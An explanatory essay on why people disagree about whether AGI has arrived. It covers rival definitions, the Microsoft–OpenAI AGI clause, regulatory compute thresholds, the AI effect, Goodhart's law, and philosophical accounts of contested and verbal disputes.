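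Hassabis made this forecast seven weeks after Brockman's welcome to the AGI era, which implied that he thought AGI had not yet arrived. 程 (2026) jokes in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* that the neighbours' AGI had arrived the month before, so Hassabis must mean AGI on a different timeline. His definition had not changed. Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026) presents the forecast alongside the full range of human cognitive abilities and the 1911 test.

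Hassabis also has reasons for his denial that don't depend on that test. In an April interview he said that models don't keep learning from experience, lose track of important information over long tasks, and still make elementary mistakes in reasoning. These claims are specific enough to check. The best reply to him is the one Chen and colleagues would give, that no individual human has every human ability either. Hassabis runs a competitor of OpenAI, so Marcus's question about financial incentives applies to him as well.

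### Which of them contradict each other?

| Claim | Denial | Can both be right? |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues: AI already has human-level general intelligence | Marcus: benchmark scores don't show that it copes reliably with new tasks | Hardly. They disagree about what the models can do |
| Chen and colleagues, as above | Hassabis: no system has every cognitive ability people have | Yes. One compares AI with individuals, the other with the species |
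| Huang in March: AI could build a billion-dollar company | Hassabis, as above | Yes. Building one company doesn't take every ability |
| Brockman: people will date AGI to about now | ARC Prize: the evidence is not there yet | Yes. It could still turn up |
| OpenAI's Charter standard, if Astra met it | Walsh: an eight-year-old can do things that Astra can't | Yes. Most paid work doesn't need those things |
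| Forrester: "competent" AGI is here | Genewein and colleagues: models are not yet "competent AGI" | Yes. Forrester asks for one domain under supervision, Genewein and colleagues for most cognitive tasks |
| Musk: superintelligence has arrived | LeCun: machines can't learn to drive as a teenager does | Only if superintelligence leaves out physical skills |

Only Marcus's dispute with Chen and colleagues is clearly about the facts, and further testing could narrow it. In most of the other disputes, each side could accept everything the other says about the machines and keep its own conclusion.

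### The contract that put a price on AGI

For nearly seven years, a declaration of AGI could have had large financial consequences. When Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, it received rights only to pre-AGI technology. OpenAI's board would decide when the company had reached AGI as its Charter defined it. The clause was meant to stop one investor from controlling a technology that might transform the economy. But it also let OpenAI make a declaration that would benefit OpenAI and end Microsoft's access to later technology.

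In December 2024 *The Information* reported that Microsoft and OpenAI had privately agreed that OpenAI would have AGI once it had systems capable of generating the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. This protected Microsoft from an early declaration of AGI, since OpenAI was losing billions of dollars a year. It is an odd definition of intelligence, because a narrow program that was very good at selling advertising could qualify, while a system that could do everything a person can would fail if competition kept its price close to its cost.

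The companies revised the deal in October 2025. Microsoft's stake in OpenAI was then worth about $135 billion, according to *Expert panel will determine AGI arrival in new Microsoft-OpenAI agreement* (Edwards, 2025). OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify it. Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including any that came after AGI (Microsoft, 2025). Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end in 2030, or earlier if the panel verified AGI. Its exclusive right to offer OpenAI's models to developers through its Azure cloud service would last until AGI.

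OpenAI still had the most to gain from a declaration, because it would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI, as TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* explains. If OpenAI owed a fifth of its revenue and took in $50 billion a year, each year of earlier verification would save it up to $10 billion. Microsoft had less to fear than before, since it would keep the products either way and had won the right to pursue AGI without OpenAI.

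In practice, AGI now meant whatever the panel accepted. The October announcement didn't specify what standard the experts would apply, and in a joint statement in February 2026 the companies said only that the contractual definition and the process were unchanged. They then dropped the arrangement. Willison, who has collected the successive wordings of the clause, dates its end to April 2026.

Brockman made his claim about Astra five months later, so no panel had to examine it and Microsoft lost nothing. Altman was right that a declaration of AGI would have no significance, at least under this contract. OpenAI still had other reasons to want people to believe the claim. Walsh pointed out that the company needs to "achieve" AGI to keep raising money, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public.

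### What laws use instead

Neither the European Union's AI Act nor California's 2025 law on frontier models bases its requirements on whether a model is AGI. The AI Act regulates "general-purpose AI models", which can competently perform a wide range of tasks, and presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. By the standard estimate of six operations per parameter per token, a model with 100 billion parameters reaches that threshold after about 17 trillion tokens. California sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

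A developer can estimate the number of operations before training starts, and a regulator can check the figure without judging the model's intelligence. But the number doesn't measure what the model can do. A more efficient method could produce a dangerous model below the threshold, so the European Commission can also designate models that fall short of it.

AI companies' safety rules tend to name particular dangerous abilities. OpenAI classed Astra as "critical" in cybersecurity, which according to Axios means it may be able to find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Because of that risk, OpenAI delayed the release for more safety tests and limited access to the most powerful cyber capabilities to a small group of trusted testers.

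## Why do the disputes persist?

Lawmakers can avoid the term AGI by counting the operations used to train a model, but most people who argue about AI still use it. Better models and tests have not brought them much closer to agreement. Some people attribute the disputes to human vanity, others to money, and others to the term never having had a single meaning. Each explanation is partly right, but they lead to different predictions about whether the disputes will end.

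### Abilities that used to come together

In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky predicted that machines would soon "read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke, have a fight", according to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* Nobody then had to rank these abilities, because an ordinary adult had all of them. Today's language models can discuss Shakespeare at length but can't grease a car. People disagree about how far the prediction has come true because they rank the abilities differently.

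Something similar happened to the word "mother". Until doctors could transfer an egg from one woman to another, the woman who gave birth was always the genetic mother too. Once these could be different women, the word's old meaning did not determine which of them was the mother, and courts had to choose.

In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute investigated whether abilities vary independently in machines. He treated language models like people sitting a set of exams and measured how much of the variation in their results a single overall factor could explain. Such a factor typically explains 40% to 60% of the variation among people. It explained 90% among 19 models with scores on five benchmarks, so abilities seem to be even more closely correlated in machines.

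Much of this is because later models are better than early ones at everything, which makes any two tests look related. The benchmarks are also all written tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming, so they can't show whether a model that does well on them can remember yesterday's conversation. When Krakauer used four benchmarks and compared shorter periods, the figure fell from 92% for models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% for those released from September 2024, when models trained to reason at length appeared. But the later group contained only four models, and random scores for four models on four tests would typically give about 60%, so the drop is very weak evidence that abilities are becoming less related. GPT-5's full marks for mathematics and zero for storing memories are much better evidence.

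This explains why passing a test designed for people settles so little, but not why people who know how uneven the models' performance is still disagree about which abilities are essential.

### The AI effect

Many AI researchers suspect that their critics will never be satisfied, because people stop counting an ability as intelligence once a machine has it. They call this tendency the *AI effect*. Wikipedia's *AI effect* traces the earliest known version of the idea to a 1970 remark by the computer scientist Bertram Raphael that AI was a collective name for problems that we don't yet know how to solve properly by computer. A better-known version is "As soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore". O'Toole (2024), in *Quote*, found three books that credit this to John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence". O'Toole's example is software for algebra and calculus, which began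 as AI research and worked so well that it became part of the study of algorithms.

That example is about the name of a research field. Moving calculus software to another branch of computer science doesn't imply anything about whether machines can think. The more serious accusation is that people redefine intelligence itself to exclude machines, and chess is the usual evidence.

In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual effort. In 1979 Douglas Hofstadter guessed that a program able to beat every human player would have general intelligence. Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 by examining about 200 million positions a second, and it could only play chess. These writers were wrong about what chess skill would bring with it, so dropping chess as a sign of general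 intelligence was a correction. Even McCarthy, who complained about the AI effect, didn't think Deep Blue was a good example of it.

It is fair to revise a test that proves to be a bad proxy, but people can use this defense to excuse any change of mind. One fair check is to ask what the critic says the machine lacks. People had expected a machine that played chess as well as Deep Blue to have other abilities too, but it couldn't read a newspaper report of its victory. A critic who can name a missing ability like this has found a fault in the proxy. If the only complaint is that we now understand how the machine works, the critic has moved the goalposts, because the brain must also work in some way.

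People disagree about whether the ability to converse is sufficient for AGI or only necessary. *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (2019) calls the use of language "a very good proxy" for general human intelligence and a necessary condition for the artificial kind. Language models have since passed short Turing tests, which is consistent with language being only necessary. But the same paper quotes Pennachin and Goertzel as saying in 2007 that the ability to hold a dialogue was sufficient. Anyone who held that view must now either accept GPT-4.5 as AGI or explain why convincing dialogue isn't enough. One reasonable explanation is that a model can converse well and still be unable to learn a job over several months.

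Some people have lowered the standard for AGI, as Forrester did when it accepted competence in a single domain. This contradicts the AI effect, which also predicts that people will only ever raise the standard.

### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once a government relies on it for control. *Goodhart's law* now usually means that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. For example, an arithmetic exam might rank pupils accurately because nobody has seen the questions. If a school gets hold of the paper and drills its pupils on it, their marks will rise much faster than their arithmetic improves.

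AI developers face strong pressure to do the same with benchmarks. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues argue that researchers chase top scores because these bring money and reputation, even though the scores are a poor guide to how models perform in real use. Krakauer points out that human testing has no equivalent of this feedback, because no one redesigns the next generation of people to pass intelligence tests.

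Chollet has suggested that we will have AGI when nobody can create a benchmark that is easy for humans but impossible for AI. This criterion has no fixed test to train for. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues quote him but are still sceptical about the ARC tests, because in practice each one becomes another benchmark for companies to beat in front of the media. The criterion also can never be met conclusively, because someone may later think of a suitable benchmark even if nobody can now.

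Goodhart's law gives critics a good reason to distrust a test they once accepted, but they can also use it as an excuse to dismiss every success. A critic who says that a model has only learned the test should expect it to fail new tests of the same ability, and the objection fails if the model passes several of them.

### Who gains from a definition?

Companies have reasons to prefer a definition they can meet. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor note in AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone* that AI leaders have promised AGI within a few years and that some of their companies' value may depend on it. Announcing AGI could attract customers and staff, while failing to deliver it might burst a bubble. Critics have interests too, since a commentator with a following among sceptics may lose readers by admitting that a machine has succeeded.

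People's interests probably explain when and how loudly they make claims about AGI better than they explain which side they take. Brockman and Huang hold the positions we would expect from what they stand to gain. But Hassabis, who has similar interests, says AGI is still years away, and Altman dismisses the term although his company raises money on the promise of building AGI. The academics who argued in *Nature* that AI already has human-level intelligence had no comparable fortune at stake. Interests also help to explain why vague definitions survive, since they let a company claim to be approaching AGI without any risk that a measurement will prove it wrong.

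Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, proposes auditing definitions for this problem. The audit covers who wrote a definition, what they gain from a particular verdict, who certifies that a system meets it, whether outsiders can check, and who may change it later. A company's financial interest makes its definition less suitable as a public standard, though it doesn't make the definition false. Similarly, people would distrust safety rules written by the firm that has to follow them. Aguilera Briones did the scoring alone, so nobody knows whether others would get the same results.

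*The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) argues more broadly that companies present AGI as the next stage of human history and themselves as its necessary stewards. It says this story is hard to challenge because it sets the terms of the debate. For instance, someone who replies that AGI is decades away has already accepted that it is coming. The claim seems true of much of the public debate, though it is hard to say what evidence would count against it.

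### Is AGI an essentially contested concept?

The philosopher W. B. Gallie thought that some disputes about words never end even when everyone is honest and well informed. In *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956), he imagines a championship in a game like skittles. One team relies on fast bowling, another on accuracy and another on spin. There are no points or referees, and the champions are whoever plays best. Each team's supporters sincerely call their own side the champions and can give good reasons. Counting fallen pins won't settle the matter, because the supporters disagree about what good play is.

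Gallie thought that art, democracy, social justice and the idea of a Christian life worked in roughly this way. He gave seven conditions for such a concept.

| Gallie's condition | Does AGI meet it? |
|---|---|
| It names an achievement that people value | Mostly. Calling a machine intelligent is praise, though some people dread AGI |
| The achievement has several parts | Yes |
| People can reasonably rank the parts differently | Yes. Different weights moved GPT-5's score from 44 to 74 |
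| What counts can change with circumstances, in ways nobody can predict | Yes. Each new kind of system raises cases that older definitions did not cover |
| Each side knows that others use the word differently, and defends its own use | Usually |
| All sides accept the authority of an original example | Doubtful |
| Competition between the uses helps to develop what the example achieved | Possibly. Rivalry has produced better tests |

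Gallie's sixth condition, that the rival parties share an original example, is the hardest for AGI to meet. People who argue about democracy can all look back to a long tradition of revolts and reforms, such as the French Revolution. There is no original AGI, so the only candidate is the human mind. Hassabis appeals to it, but Legg and Hutter's formula doesn't mention people. Aguilera Briones finds that intelligence has several of Gallie's features but leaves open whether the rival parties share an example.

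Gallie included the last two conditions to separate contested concepts from confused ones, in which people argue only because they haven't noticed they are using one word for two or more ideas. The concept of AGI looks at least partly confused. Aguilera Briones, for example, treats Chollet's learning efficiency and Hendrycks and colleagues' ability scores as different quantities rather than rival estimates of the same one. If so, using separate words would end much of the argument.

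People also disagree about how to define AGI because they hold different values. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) calls AGI a *thick* concept, one that both describes and judges something, as "courageous" does. For example, a definition based on economically valuable work gives no weight to looking after your own children, because nobody pays you for it. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) accepts that every definition of AGI contains values, but then claims that its own five conditions for a system's architecture are non-evaluative, even though choosing those five required a judgment about what matters.

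Disputes about AGI seem easier to settle than disputes about democracy. A machine that could do everything any person can do, including physical work, would satisfy nearly every definition based on capability, whatever weights people preferred. Only people who also require feelings or experience would still object. Disputes about democracy have no such end point, because giving more power to elected majorities can mean giving less to someone else. Most of the disagreement about AGI may last only as long as machines' abilities remain uneven, though that could be a long time.

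### Banning the word

In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), the philosopher David Chalmers presents a method for finding out whether people who argue about a word disagree about anything else. He begins with a story from William James in which a man walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps to the opposite side, always facing him. The man goes round the squirrel if "going round" means passing to its north, east, south and west, but not if it means passing its front, side and back. Everyone agrees about how the man and the squirrel moved, so once they separate the two meanings they have nothing left to argue about.

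Separating the meanings of a disputed word isn't always easy, because people often can't define the words they use. Chalmers therefore suggests banning the word. The two sides then check whether they still disagree about any part of the original argument that they can state without it. If they do, the argument was at least partly about facts or values; otherwise, it was probably verbal.

Imagine that Maya, who runs a software company, says AGI is here, and Tom, who manages an accounts department, says it is years away. A friend bans the word "AGI", along with substitutes such as "human-level AI" and "real intelligence", and asks each to restate their claim.

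Maya says that today's best models answer questions about law, medicine and programming better than most adults. Tom has used them and agrees, but he says no current model could join his department and still be useful a year later without someone constantly correcting it. Maya has tried something similar and agrees. Chalmers recommends giving each meaning of X its own label when the question is "What is X?" The friend calls Maya's standard AGI₁ and Tom's AGI₂. Maya and Tom now accept that AGI₁ exists and AGI₂ doesn't, so their argument about whether AGI is here was verbal.

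The friend then asks when AGI₂ will arrive. Maya expects it within a year because she thinks a model that keeps good notes can learn any office job. Tom expects it to take ten years because he thinks notes can't replace learning. Their argument over the word had hidden this real disagreement about the future.

"Learning" might now be causing the same trouble as "AGI", so the friend bans that word too. Maya predicts that a model with a file of notes would make fewer mistakes in its sixth month in the accounts department than in its first, and Tom predicts that it wouldn't. They can find out by giving such a model the job for six months and counting its mistakes each month.

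Suppose Maya and Tom also agree about all of that, but Maya still insists that today's models should be called AGI. The friend asks why the name matters. Maya answers that governments should already be requiring safety tests for such models, which Tom thinks would be premature. They should argue about safety tests without mentioning AGI, because the word would add nothing to either side's reasons.

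Finally, Tom says that the models don't understand anything. If he means that they would give wrong answers in some situation, he can describe the situation and the claim can be checked. He may mean instead that the models have no inner experience, as in the objections about empathy and consciousness. He might not be able to put this in other words, but that wouldn't make the dispute merely verbal. Chalmers allows for a few concepts so basic that you can't state a disagreement about them without using the word itself.

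Cohnitz (2020) points out in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements* that calling a dispute "merely verbal" suggests people should declare it over. That advice suits Maya and Tom's first argument. But Chalmers stresses that words sometimes matter because something else depends on them. Whether an act counts as murder or torture has serious consequences even if everyone agrees about what happened. The same was true of the term "AGI" while a contract between Microsoft and OpenAI depended on it.

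### Should people stop using the term?

Narayanan and Kapoor want people to stop treating AGI as a milestone. They contrast it with the atomic bomb, which was a sensible goal for the Manhattan Project because nobody could miss the explosion and its effects were immediate. They expect neither to be true of AGI. When OpenAI released its o3 model in 2025, some prominent commentators called it a kind of AGI while others saw only a marginal improvement. Whatever people call a new model, businesses need time to build products around it, retrain their staff and reorganise. Electricity and computers took decades to spread through the economy. Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish a system's capability from its power, which depends on what people allow it to control. A business or government could not learn from a declaration of AGI how quickly people will adopt a system or how much control they will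 give it.

They also think that a definition based on economic effects can't work as a test, because it describes the world as well as the machine. Whether an AI can outperform a medical researcher depends partly on whether people let it run large experiments on patients, and no laboratory could find that out by examining the AI alone.

This is a strong case against planning around a single announcement. The claim that the effects will be slow is less secure, because it assumes that AI will spread as earlier technologies did. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that AI might greatly speed up AI research, and they want early warning systems for this. They also note that a system could meet a definition of AGI without being close to improving itself, or the reverse. If so, it makes more sense to watch for self-improvement directly than to wait for AGI.

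Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object mainly to making AGI the goal of AI research. They think sharing the term makes researchers believe they agree when they don't, and lets them put off deciding which kinds of generality are worth having. They recommend many specific goals, chosen with help from other disciplines and from the people AI affects. If the field needs a single aim, they propose supporting and benefiting people. That aim is even vaguer than most definitions of AGI, though they reply that there are established ways to check whether a technology meets people's needs.

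One argument for keeping the term is that a common goal can bring together people who work on separate problems. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues accept that strong agreement may be crucial for something like the climate crisis, but don't think AI research should assume it needs the same. They also admit that they can't rule out a better account of AGI that avoids their objections. Another argument is that AGI can be a useful aspiration without a precise endpoint. The writer Jasmine Sun collected more than twenty definitions in connection with jasmi.news' *agi (disambiguation)* and, according to Narayanan and Kapoor, concluded that AGI is better understood as an aspiration than as a technical milestone.

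People also need a short name for the possibility that machines will do most of what people do, so that they can plan for it and debate it publicly. A finance ministry might want to know what would happen to income tax if software did most office work, and voters can't be expected to discuss this as a profile of ten test scores. The word "poverty" is useful in the same way. Governments draw the poverty line in different places, but people still use the word to say what worries them, and careful statisticians state which line they used.

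Replacing the term "AGI" might not help much. Dario Amodei avoids it and writes about "powerful AI", which also needs a definition. By November 2026 people were having much the same argument about "superintelligence". Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that even "AI" does not refer to a coherent set of technologies. *Language Models* (2023) reports the psychologist Alison Gopnik's view that there is no such thing as general intelligence, "natural or artificial", only many capabilities, and that no single agent can have all of them to the highest degree. If she is right, any replacement term that assumes a single general ability will have the same problem.

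The term "AGI" is worth keeping as the name of a subject, but it is a bad basis for decisions. A contract, law or forecast should either state what a system must do to count as AGI or not depend on AGI at all. Microsoft and OpenAI chose the second option when they replaced their AGI clause with a fixed date, as natlikethat notes in *Why there is no AGI*.
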